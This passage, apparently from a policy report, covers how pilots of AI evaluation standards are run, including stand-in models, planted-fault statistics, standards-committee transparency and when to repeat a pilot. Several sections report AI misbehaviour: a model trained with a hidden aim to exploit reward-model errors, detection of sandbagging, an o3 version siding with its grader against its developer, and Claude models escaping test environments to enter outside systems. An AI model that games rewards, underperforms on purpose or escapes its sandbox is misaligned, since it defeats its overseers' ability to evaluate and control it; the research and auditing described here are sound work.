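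The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders do not know who the government's evaluators are and cannot check their assumptions. It argues that this secrecy invites suspicion of favouritism when the White House approves a model and similar doubts when it restricts one, as it did with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. AEF-1 would not settle these doubts, because its rule on control of an evaluator does not cover control by a president.

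For a standards body, the end of publication may be the bigger loss. A committee can read in the o1 report which tests the institutes ran and how the comparison models did, but it has no such information when a government keeps a test's method and results to itself. An organiser who wants to include a government's tests in a pilot should therefore get the government to agree in advance to publish the method, the number of attempts and the scores, with any dangerous details removed.

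### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Organisers who cannot get a closed model can test a stand-in instead. In the 2024 enclave trial, GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the British institute's secret questions. These were enough to test the procedure, but not to show whether Anthropic or the institute would trust an enclave with real secrets. Another pilot, two years later, was the first to show that a developer would.

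Government institutes have also used stand-ins to test together. Their network began in November 2024 and has ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI, the British institute, says the network aims for internationally recognised ways of evaluating advanced AI.

| Joint test | Systems | Subject |
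|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, false statements about a supplied text, several languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Agents built on open-weight and closed models | Data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity |

Meta, Mistral and Google had published the weights of the models in the first two tests, so institutes could study them without negotiating with the developers. Llama 3.1 405B was also among the strongest open-weight models at the time. The institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first test, mainly to learn how to test together. They found that small differences in how teams set up the same test could change the scores. Two teams can get different results from the same model if one compresses it to fit on fewer chips or gives it different instructions.

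*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the second test, which used more than 6,000 newly translated questions in languages from French to Telugu. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the difference depended on the type of harm. The reliability of the automated judges also varied by language. The institutes concluded that they needed translations that suit each culture, clearer instructions for human annotators and more thorough checks of the automated judges. They could learn all of this from models well below the frontier, because flaws in a translation don't depend on which model is tested.

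The third test, in which Kenya's institute wrote its fraud tasks, was even more clearly about method. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) states that the institutes focused on problems with testing agents rather than on the results or the models' capabilities. A committee could use the report to write instructions for testers, but basing a threshold on it would be a mistake.

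None of the three tests could show how a more capable closed model would behave. A company that hosts its own model can also add filters that block dangerous questions and answers, but a downloaded model comes without them. The missing filters may make a downloaded stand-in look less safe than the product it represents, while its lower capability may make it look safer. The organisers cannot tell from the stand-in alone which effect is larger.

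A sister model is not necessarily a safe substitute either. Apollo Research compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, after some additional training of its own. According to MINT Research, in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the system that graded it, against its developer's wishes, 87% of the time, while an earlier version did so 40% of the time. An organiser who used the earlier version as a stand-in for the later one would have underestimated this behaviour by more than half. Apollo Research has nevertheless suggested starting pilots of its proposed training assessments with an outdated training run, which makes sense if the aim is to practise the assessment rather than judge the current model.

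Open-weight stand-ins are better than closed models for measuring disagreement between evaluators, because every evaluator can keep an identical copy that never changes. The network's ten members would be enough for the kind of trial ISO recommends. If each measured the same model twice, the estimate of random error would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(1 ÷ 20) = 44%. The test in ten languages could not fully measure disagreement between evaluators, because different people judged different languages. A lower score in Kiswahili than in Korean could have come from the model, the translation or the annotators.

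### Anthropic's auditing game

If a stand-in model lacks the fault that the organisers want to find, they can add it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams of researchers to discover it.

The aim involved reward models, AI systems that score another model's answers during training. The researchers invented a list of errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They taught the model about these errors through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit some of the errors. The model began adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. It also exploited errors that it had learned about only from the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models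 and not just a set of habits.

The four teams did not know the aim or how the researchers had trained the model. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. They examined the model's internal workings, prompted it to behave in revealing ways and searched the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not discover the aim.

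This result suggests that access matters, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team failed for some other reason, such as bad luck, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. A pilot could test the effect properly by randomly assigning, say, 12 teams to two levels of access.

If the effect is real, many pilots give evaluators too little access to find a hidden aim. NIST's testers in ARIA could only exchange text with the applications. In the double-blind pilot, AVERI graded Gemini's answers but never saw its weights. An enclave could in principle give evaluators more access, since a developer could approve code that examines the model's internals and sends out only a summary. The evaluator would then have some of the advantages of the three successful teams without being able to copy the model. Training data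 would be harder to provide this way because there is so much of it and companies guard it closely.

Even evaluators with good access to a model cannot always tell whether it is deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) tested ten ways of detecting it. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team could not reliably identify them, even when it could look inside the models. Training the models on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes also improved the models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

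### What it means to find 12 of 15 planted faults

Organisers can plant faults to estimate a test's sensitivity, meaning the share of faults it finds. If they plant one fault in each of 15 copies of an open-weight model and the test finds 12 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 12 ÷ 15 = 80%.

With only 15 faults, the true figure could be quite different. To find the lower end of a 95% interval, the organisers look for the sensitivity s at which the test would find 12 or more faults only 2.5% of the time:

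C(15,12)s¹²(1 − s)³ + C(15,13)s¹³(1 − s)² + C(15,14)s¹⁴(1 − s) + s¹⁵ = 0.025

This gives s = 52%. The upper end is 96%, the sensitivity at which the test would find 12 or fewer faults only 2.5% of the time. The test could therefore miss anywhere from one fault in 25 to nearly half of them.

The calculation assumes that the 15 results are independent. But if the organisers planted three versions each of five kinds of fault, and the test found every version of four kinds and none of the fifth, they have in effect learned about only five faults.

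| What the organisers count | Found | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 independent faults | 12 | 80% | 52–96% |
| 60 independent faults | 48 | 80% | 68–89% |
| 5 kinds of fault | 4 | 80% | 28–99% |

Sixty faults give a much narrower interval than 15, but only if they differ enough from one another. Adding ten more versions of the same five kinds would barely narrow it.

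Sensitivity also affects what the organisers can conclude when a pilot finds nothing. In the earlier example, two of ten developers had a faulty system, and five of the ten, chosen at random, took part. With a sensitivity of 80%, the chance of finding the fault is 66%. At the two ends of the sensitivity interval for 15 independent faults, the chance is 46% and about 75%. The organisers should publish that range along with the result, because finding no fault is much weaker evidence when the chance of finding one was 46% than when it was 75%.

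They also need to run the test on copies with no planted fault, because a test that flags everything would find all 15 faulty copies. If the test flags none of 15 sound copies, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate still extends to 22%. If two of ten systems were faulty, a test with that false-alarm rate and 80% sensitivity would flag, on average, 1.7 sound systems and 1.6 faulty ones.

All these figures apply only to faults like those the organisers planted. A test that finds 80% of the models with a fondness for chocolate may find far fewer of those that have learned to hide a skill at hacking. Organisers also cannot plant a skill that the stand-in is too weak to learn, so they still need a frontier model when the risk depends on capability. To make the figures more informative, they can ask people who did not write the test to design the faults, and can report the results separately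 for each level of access.

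## Tracing participants' influence in a standards body's records

After a pilot ends, a committee may turn the results into a standard. Companies that took part can still influence the text by sending comments, joining the committee or talking to its members. Anyone who later wonders whether a company was responsible for a surprising threshold in the standard has to work that out from the committee's records.

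### Following one threshold from draft to publication

Suppose the first draft of a standard based on the test of 100 hacking tasks sets the threshold at 30, and the published version sets it at 50. Company A, whose model completed 45 tasks in the pilot, no longer needs extra safeguards. An investigator could use the records in this order:

1. The call for participants, for any condition that kept out people likely to oppose a higher threshold.
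2. The list of applicants and refusals, to see who is missing and why.
3. The conflict declarations, to find out who had a stake in the threshold and which roles they held.
4. The successive drafts, to date the change from 30 to 50.
5. The comments and the editors' responses, to see who asked for the change and why the editors agreed.
6. The ballots, to see whether anyone voted against the text because of it.
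7. The published text, to check whether the change survived or came later than the last draft.

The comments are usually the most useful of these. If only company A asked for 50, did so a month before the change, and gave reasons that the editors then repeated, its request very likely caused the change. If two universities with no stake also asked for 50, the committee might have raised the threshold without company A. If no comment mentions 50, somebody may have suggested it in a meeting, so the investigator would need the minutes too.

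Counting accepted comments is quicker but can make editors seem to favour one group when they treat both alike, because the groups may send different kinds of comments. Suppose developers and civil society groups send 100 comments each. The developers send 80 corrections to the wording and 20 requests for changes of substance, while the civil society groups send 20 corrections and 80 requests for changes of substance. If the editors accept 70% of all corrections and 20% of all substantive changes, they accept 60 comments from the developers (56 + 4) and 30 from the civil society groups (14 + 16).

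### What each standards body makes public

NIST, JTC 21 and SC 42 differ greatly in how much of their records an outsider can see. JTC 21 is the joint committee that writes AI standards for the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. SC 42 is the AI committee that ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

| Record | NIST | JTC 21 | SC 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for participants | Public for ARIA | No single call; people apply through a national body | As for JTC 21 |
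| Applicants and refusals | Not public for ARIA | Not public, though some national bodies list their members | Not public, apart from some office-holders |
| Conflict declarations | None public for ARIA | None public | None public |
| Drafts | Usually public | Closed until a late public enquiry | Mostly confidential |
| Comments and responses | Comments often public, with names | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |
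| Ballots | No vote | National bodies vote | National bodies vote |
| Final text | Free | Usually for sale | Usually for sale |

NIST is the easiest of the three to follow. It published a comment in which Apollo Research argued that clear guidance and standards could help small businesses compete on equal terms, so readers can compare it with what NIST wrote later. The same comparison doesn't work for ARIA's submissions, which could be anonymous. The dated plans show when NIST made all three kinds of testing compulsory, but not whether a prospective participant had asked for the change.

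The IEEE, an association of engineers that also writes standards, normally lists a standard's working group members and voters at the front of the text. Readers can look up where those people worked, but the list doesn't show how each person voted.

At SC 42 and JTC 21, most of the useful records are closed while work is under way. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) covers European and international AI standards in its *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The newsletter warns that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body.

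Secrecy matters more at JTC 21 because its work carries legal weight. The committee is writing "harmonised" standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission approves such a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have access to harmonised standards that have become part of EU law, but a standard reaches that stage only after the committee has finished debating it.

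In February 2026, the European Commission replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that agendas, minutes and working drafts stay on a platform open only to members. The platform's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so even officials with access cannot use it to count how many members work for AI companies. Anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national body during the public enquiry. An outsider could compare that draft with the published standard, but would miss any earlier changes.

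The inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. It wanted the Commission to make sure the public could see the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The inquiry ended in November without a finding of maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission reviews the standards properly but should encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

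The Ombudsman had also asked about applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission rejected this, saying it would bar companies that provide AI systems from JTC 21 and deprive the committee of their expertise. A conflict-of-interest rule can therefore be strict enough to keep frontier developers out of a committee. The disclosure that the Observatory demanded would not have required anyone to leave.

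The Commission was stricter about who checks the finished text. It had used the consultancy EY to assess draft standards in other fields. EY has clients in the industry and staff on JTC 21, and the Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory had no official list of employers, so it made its own. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, added others whom colleagues had named in posts, and found a few more through conference biographies and similar pages, identifying 143 people in all (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

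| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. The American companies were more likely to have several people on the committee. Microsoft and IBM, for example, had four current employees each.

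The Observatory says that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership, but it sees no reason to think the gaps favour one group. The list may overrepresent consultants, however, because they can win clients by advertising their committee work on LinkedIn, while civil servants gain little from it. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 on the Observatory's list, 57 would be missing from the list. The share from corporations and consultancies could then be anywhere from 78 ÷ 200 = 39%, if none of the 57 came from them, to (78 + 57) ÷ 200 = 68%, if all of them did. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reported 300 or more experts, which would make the range wider still.

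The Commission conceded in January 2025 that industry still made up the majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that, in a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

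The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. In the Observatory's list, 65 people, or 45%, are from outside corporations and consultancies. If the 24 consultants described themselves as independents in the questionnaire, adding them would bring the total to 89, or 62%. The Commission's reply doesn't define "independents" or give the number of responses, and only members can see the full results. A consultant may be independent or may be speaking for a client, so the Observatory wants consultants to name their clients.

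The committee's secretariat did not answer the Observatory's request for a list of participants. CEN and CENELEC later supplied a statement for the Commission's reply. The statement describes their rules and their efforts to inform the public, including a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, but does not address the Observatory's figures.

Lists from national standards bodies are a more reliable source. These bodies run "mirror" committees that decide how their country will vote, and a few publish the members' names. By the Observatory's count, industry has more than half of the seats in France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Civil society has 4% of the seats in France and two of 89 in the United Kingdom. All three countries vote on European standards, so their committees may be a better place to look for influence than JTC 21's working groups.

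Much less information is available on SC 42. The Observatory reports that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chairs it and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA lead some of its working groups. The Observatory found no recent figures for the membership as a whole. A 2004 study of ISO found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%, but this was long before SC 42 existed.

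### Why a seat is not influence

Most members of a standards committee do little of the writing. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the text. If those five all work for developers, they could write the whole draft even though developers hold only a third of the committee's seats. A company could also hold ten seats and have little influence on the text if the people in them never read the documents.

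A company's seats are also hard to count, because a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert, whom the Observatory does not name, recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points and later realising they all had the same line manager. The minutes might record this as agreement among seven countries, and a ballot by country would not correct the mistake.

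Some of the most influential participants have no vote. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, cannot vote on European standards, but it leads the working group that is drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and pointed out problems with their scope, structure and level of detail. Editors have good reason to listen to them, because the Commission can refuse to approve the finished text.

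The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage AI, shows what an influential position can and cannot achieve. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at SC 42 and was also the editor for the corresponding work at JTC 21. According to an expert active in both committees, large American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt the standard. JTC 21 instead agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission ruled that the standard was unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement on quality management, partly because it deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

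The Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some people it interviewed suspect that large companies wanted delays. That is possible, but the records would look much the same if the companies had sincerely preferred a single worldwide standard.

The case also shows that an investigator may need to examine records from before the committee's first draft. More than a third of the standards under development at JTC 21 were very similar to existing ISO/IEC ones. The Observatory found a named editor for seven of the ISO/IEC standards, and six of the seven worked for companies. Anyone who compared only JTC 21's own drafts would find no change to attribute to those editors, because their wording was already in the first draft.

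### The EU's assessment list, 2019–2020

Two earlier pilots show what can be traced when organisers publish a draft, collect feedback and publish a revision. Both dealt with questionnaires rather than tests of AI systems, but their organisers also had to decide whose suggestions to accept.

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission wrote a list of questions that organisations could use to check whether their own AI was trustworthy. The questions covered seven requirements, including transparency, fairness and accountability. A pilot of the list began that June. According to Insight Centre's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, it collected feedback through an online survey, in-depth interviews with European organisations, and the Commission's discussion forum, the European AI Alliance.

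More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. They were volunteers, since survey participants had to register and the organisations interviewed had responded to a call. The total doesn't distinguish between a company that tried the list on a product and a person who filled in a survey.

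The group presented the final version on 17 July 2020. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* describes the change as revising a prototype into a tool for developers and deployers. Both versions are public, so anyone can compare the questions. But these accounts attribute the revisions to the pilot as a whole, without tying any change to a named participant.

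The three channels also differ in how well they could support such a link. Survey totals might show that 200 people found a question unclear, but not who suggested the new wording. Interview notes could contain a company's exact suggestion and the company's reasons for it. If the organisers had published a short table listing each revision, its channel and the type of organisation that requested it, readers could have checked for a pattern without learning anyone's name.

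### The OECD's reporting framework, 2024–2026

Under the Hiroshima Process, the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, for a way to monitor whether companies follow it. The OECD designed a questionnaire and, on 22 July 2024, announced a pilot that would run until 6 September (announcement reproduced in IEU Monitoring, 2024). This gave companies less than seven weeks in the middle of summer to take part.

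The OECD (2025) reported that some of the world's largest developers of advanced AI had contributed to the final framework, released in February 2025. The requirements were light, because the companies described their own practices and nobody tested their models.

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* summarises what the participants wanted:

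| Request or concern | Who would probably gain |
|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions and improve the formatting | Everyone who fills in the questionnaire |
| Clarify instructions and explain key terms | Companies that answer and people who compare the answers |
| Align the questions with other voluntary reporting | Mainly companies that already report elsewhere |
| Protect sensitive information | Mainly companies with something to keep secret |

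The G7 planned to use this feedback in a revised framework. The summary attributes the requests to participants in general, so readers can tell only that the group asked for such changes. A large developer may have pressed for confidentiality, but so might a small company with one valuable product. To establish influence, an investigator would need the individual responses and the version of the questionnaire that each company saw.

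The later history suggests that the questionnaire took too long for small companies, and that the pilot either missed this problem or left it unsolved. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports that 19 companies had their first responses published in April 2025, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives an eventual total of 25 reports for the first round. In June 2026, after more feedback and another pilot, the OECD (2026) launched a streamlined version meant in particular to help small and medium-sized companies take part. A large developer with a compliance department is unlikely to notice that a questionnaire takes too long for a company of 20 people, so the first pilot would have been a poor way to find this out if it relied mostly on large developers. Smaller companies may also have stayed away because they saw no benefit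 in reporting.

### A Delphi panel on evaluation practices

Organisers can make influence easier to trace by asking each group separately what it wants, for example with the Delphi method. Panel members answer a questionnaire individually, see a summary of everyone's answers and may then revise their own, usually over several rounds. Because they don't argue face to face, a senior or confident person has less chance to sway the others.

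In June 2026, Evals-Consensus published guidance on how to build, document, maintain, use and report AI evaluations. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the guidance followed a public consultation and a Delphi study, and that people and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting it. According to a summary, circulated on social media, of a 2026 Delphi study that was probably the same one, the panel had 121 people in four groups. These groups, which included AI labs and auditors, endorsed different practices. That is a reason to suspect that the choice of participants matters, but without the figures for each group it doesn't show which practices the labs opposed.

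The size of each group on a panel can decide the outcome even if the level of support within each group stays the same. Suppose a panel of 120 people votes on whether evaluators should publish the results for every test item, and a practice needs two-thirds support to pass. Of the people from AI labs, 40% are in favour, compared with 80% of everyone else. If 30 of the 120 come from labs, the practice gets 12 + 72 = 84 votes, or 70%, and passes. If 60 come from labs, it gets 24 + 48 = 72 votes, or 60%, and fails. Readers couldn't see this effect from the final list of approved practices alone, but if the support within each group were also published, they could work out the result for a panel with a different mix.

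Whoever writes the questionnaire also has influence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) contains a systematic review of evaluation practices. The results went into a Delphi study on consensus standards, which was still under way and appears to be the study behind the June guidance. The reviewers acknowledge that they relied on highly cited work, which may underrepresent newer or marginal views, and that much of the selection was subjective. To reduce the bias, they had two people work on each step and asked outside experts for comments. Still, the panel's votes could not show whether anyone wanted a practice that wasn't on the questionnaire.

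The signatures on the public statement are weaker evidence of a company's influence than the panel's answers. A company may sign because it helped to write the guidance, already follows it, or has seen its competitors sign. An investigator should therefore look for the company's first-round answers, which it gave before seeing what the others thought.

### Influence that leaves no record

Even complete records would not show anyone's motives or what a committee would have written if a company had stayed away. The committee that raised the threshold from 30 to 50 might have done so anyway after further tests.

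Much of the persuasion also happens outside the documents. One JTC 21 expert told the Observatory that a member can abstain in a way that makes everyone else object, or ask for clarification at the right moment. The minutes would record only the abstention or the question. Colleagues can settle a disagreement over dinner. A member may also decide not to propose a strict requirement because a large company is sure to oppose it, which leaves no draft, comment or vote to find.

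A company can have the most influence on a standard before anyone keeps minutes. Kris Shrishak, a researcher who long took part in European AI standardisation, told the Observatory that a standard often starts as an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can supply the starting text. An investigator could compare the first draft with that policy only if the company has published the policy.

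Finally, the records cannot show whether a change was good. Company A may have had a selfish reason to ask for a threshold of 50 and still have been right.

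## Stating what the standard covers and when to repeat the pilot

Few users of a standard will read the committee's drafts and comments, so a bank that wants to know whether a passing score means anything for its own software needs the main facts about the pilot in the standard itself. The standards body can supply them in a coverage statement of a page or less that lists which systems the organisers tested, which risks they tested for, and which parts of the standard are based on the results.

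### What to put in a coverage statement

The statement should give the participants' capability relative to the strongest systems available at the time of the pilot, because readers two years later will not know what "six leading models" meant. The simplest way is to report results on a public benchmark for both the participants and the strongest model. A date is not enough, because weak and strong models are available in the same month.

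The standard should give as much space to the risks that organisers did not test in the pilot as to those they did. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broad endorsement of the system. The same mistake about a standard would have wider effects, because every assessment that follows it would have the same gap.

The statement should also report how many developers declined, how many dropped out and how many the organisers turned away, with the reasons. The AI Evaluator Forum asks evaluators who work inside AI companies to be open about the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation, and the statement should include those details too. It should also state whether each threshold came from the pilot's data, experts' judgement or an older document.

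A statement for an imaginary pilot of the 100 hacking tasks, with six mid-range models, might read as follows:

> Between March and May 2026, the organisers tested six language models from six developers. These models solved 18–35% of the tasks on a public hacking benchmark, while the strongest model on sale at the time solved 82%. The pilot covered attacks on websites and office networks, but not attacks on industrial equipment, attacks by several AI agents working together, or models that hide their abilities. Evaluators could give the models instructions and tools but could not inspect their internal workings. The organisers invited nine developers. Two frontier developers did not take part, because one wanted to see the scored tasks in advance and the other could not get its lawyers' approval in time. The organisers turned away a third company because it owned part of the firm that ran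 the tests. The models completed between 3 and 19 of the 100 tasks. The scoring instructions are based on the pilot. A panel of security experts chose the threshold of 30, which the pilot could not test because no model came close enough to it. All six models failed the same 41 tasks, which the standard keeps and marks as untested.

An electricity company could see at once that a good score is not evidence that its power stations are safe from attack. A regulator could see that the threshold is an informed guess. Readers could also work out that a conflict-of-interest rule explains why one of the three absent companies didn't take part, but not why the two frontier companies didn't, and that the organisers could have kept the company affected by the rule by hiring a different testing firm.

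A committee may be reluctant to print this because it makes the standard look unfinished. It may prefer a vaguer sentence about "a diverse group of industry participants", which would be of little use to anyone who was not at the pilot.

### Nine companies in the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had trouble with vague summaries in one of its own pilots. The agency normally reviews medical software one product at a time. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to test whether it could appraise the company that makes the software and then review that company's products more lightly. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports what the agency learned.

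In one part of the pilot, FDA staff re-reviewed products using a summary of a company appraisal in place of some of the usual software documents. They concluded that the summary should be either a bare statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report for reviewers to study. Summaries in between "prompted more questions than they answered", especially among reviewers who had no first-hand experience of the appraisals. Readers of a coverage statement are in the same position as those reviewers, so they need figures and reasons.

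The FDA selected nine companies in September 2017, including Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson and Pear Therapeutics (Mezher, 2018, *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health Pre-Cert Program*). A footnote in the agency's report attributes the number to the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires federal agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before collecting the same information from ten or more people or organisations. Other American agencies that run pilots may also have to choose between a small group and an extra approval.

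Nine companies turned out to be too few. The FDA had also limited formal use of the new approach to products on its De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent already on the market. The nine had few such products, so the agency could not try its approach on a broad sample. Even if the FDA had drawn the nine at random, there would have been a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that a problem affecting one software maker in ten was absent from the whole group.

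The companies in the FDA's pilot volunteered rather than being drawn at random, and the pilot was about companies with "a robust culture of quality and organizational excellence". The FDA did see differences among them. Some could show that they followed their written procedures, while more mature ones could point to occasions when they had used their own data to improve a product. But a pilot with such companies is better for learning what good practice looks like than for testing whether an appraisal would catch a careless company with impressive paperwork.

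The FDA had trouble comparing the companies, too. It could require them to hand over only what the law already required. They volunteered much more, but in forms that were hard to reconcile. The agency collected 250 performance indicators and measures from the companies, a public workshop, public comments and published research. It had deliberately begun the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early, and it later found the results too unspecific to support regulatory decisions. This drawback of an open-ended first round is a reason to plan a second one with the criteria fixed in advance.

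When the FDA approves a new kind of device by the De Novo route, it can set special conditions that later equivalent devices must also meet. Conditions written for a pilot participant's product would therefore have legally bound competitors that had never joined the pilot. A threshold based on six AI models would likewise apply to developers outside the pilot once a law or contract cited it.

By 2020 the FDA was working with additional "test case" companies and still thought more testing was necessary. It ended the pilot in September 2022, 62 months after the launch, and concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under existing law. It wanted new powers from Congress, not a larger group, and meanwhile continued to develop its methods under the powers it had. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned the agency early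 on that it lacked the authority. Fifty participants would have given the FDA more devices to study, but could not have given it that authority.

The 2022 report is close to a good coverage statement. It gives the size of the group, the reason for the limit, and the main change the pilot failed to support, which was replacing product-by-product checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. But because much of what the companies supplied was confidential, its observations about them are general, and readers cannot tell whether all nine shared a practice or only a few did.

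### When to run the pilot again

A statement of what the standard covers goes out of date as AI improves. The standards body should decide before publication which events will lead to a new pilot, because afterwards every company that has passed the test will have a reason to want it unchanged.

A large gain in capability is the most predictable of these events. In the model statement, the best participant solved 35% of the public benchmark and failed 65%. The committee could agree to repeat the pilot once the strongest model on sale solves half of what the best participant failed:

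35 + 65 ÷ 2 = 67.5%

The strongest model was already at 82%, so the standard would be due for another pilot on the day it was published. The committee could still publish it, but should recruit a frontier model for that pilot at the same time. If the second pilot included the 82% model, the next one would be due at 82 + 18 ÷ 2 = 91%.

An incident can also expose a gap in coverage. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The 100 hacking tasks measure what a model can do when an evaluator asks it to attack something, so a score on them doesn't show whether the model might attack a system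 without being asked.

Not every incident justifies a new pilot. If the standard covers that kind of harm and the system had passed, the organisers should find out why the test missed the harm and pilot a revised version. If the harm falls outside the standard's scope, they can say so in the coverage statement straight away and leave the committee to decide whether to widen the scope.

The third event is the arrival of a new kind of participant, such as the first small company or the first maker of AI agents to use a test that the organisers tried only on chatbots from large developers. The OECD's reporting questionnaire needed a shorter version for small companies after large ones had used it. A trial with three or four of these new participants may be enough, since the organisers already know how the test works for everyone else.

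A new pilot is different from retesting a product. Desai describes a certification for AI agents that includes new technical tests every quarter. These tests can show that an agent has become less safe, but repeating the same test will not show that the test has become too easy.

### A rule for bunched scores

Scores that bunch together near the top or bottom of the scale are the fourth reason for a new pilot, and the easiest to check with numbers. The committee could take the latest system from each of the last ten developers to use the test, and repeat the pilot if five or more score above 90%, or five or more score below 10%. With invented scores on the 100 hacking tasks, the rule works like this:

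| Year | Tasks completed by the ten systems | Below 10 | Above 90 | New pilot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 12, 19, 24, 27, 33, 41, 48, 57, 62 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 31, 44, 52, 63, 70, 78, 85, 91, 93, 96 | 0 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 58, 74, 83, 91, 92, 94, 95, 96, 97, 99 | 0 | 7 | Yes |

The ends of the scale are a problem because large improvements barely show there. Suppose a developer triples its model's odds of completing a task. A model that completed 50% of the tasks will now complete 75%, while one that completed 95% will now complete 98.3%. If the tasks are independent and equally hard, the random error in the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ has a standard deviation of

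√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ 100)

The error for the first model is 6.6 points, so its gain of 25 points is 3.8 times the error and easy to detect. The error for the second is 2.5 points, so its gain of 3.3 points is only 1.3 times the error and could easily be luck.

Ten developers are a small sample, so the rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. If 30% of all systems score above 90, five or more of the ten will do so by chance 15% of the time, and the committee will repeat the pilot earlier than it needed to. If 70% of all systems score above 90, fewer than five of the ten will do so 5% of the time, and the committee won't repeat the pilot when it should. Taking only one system from each developer helps, because otherwise a company with six versions of the same model could trigger the rule by itself.

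The committee should also check what it uses the scores for. In year 3, all ten systems score far above the threshold of 30, so the test still correctly shows that they need safeguards. But it can no longer support a second threshold, such as one for models too dangerous to release, because a much more capable system scores only slightly higher, at 99 instead of 92.

Scores that bunch at the safe end may mean that the chatbots are safe. If ten chatbots give almost no unsafe answers, even to new questions, and the test still detects a fault planted in a stand-in system, there is little need for a new pilot.

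### Mandatory audits without an agreed method

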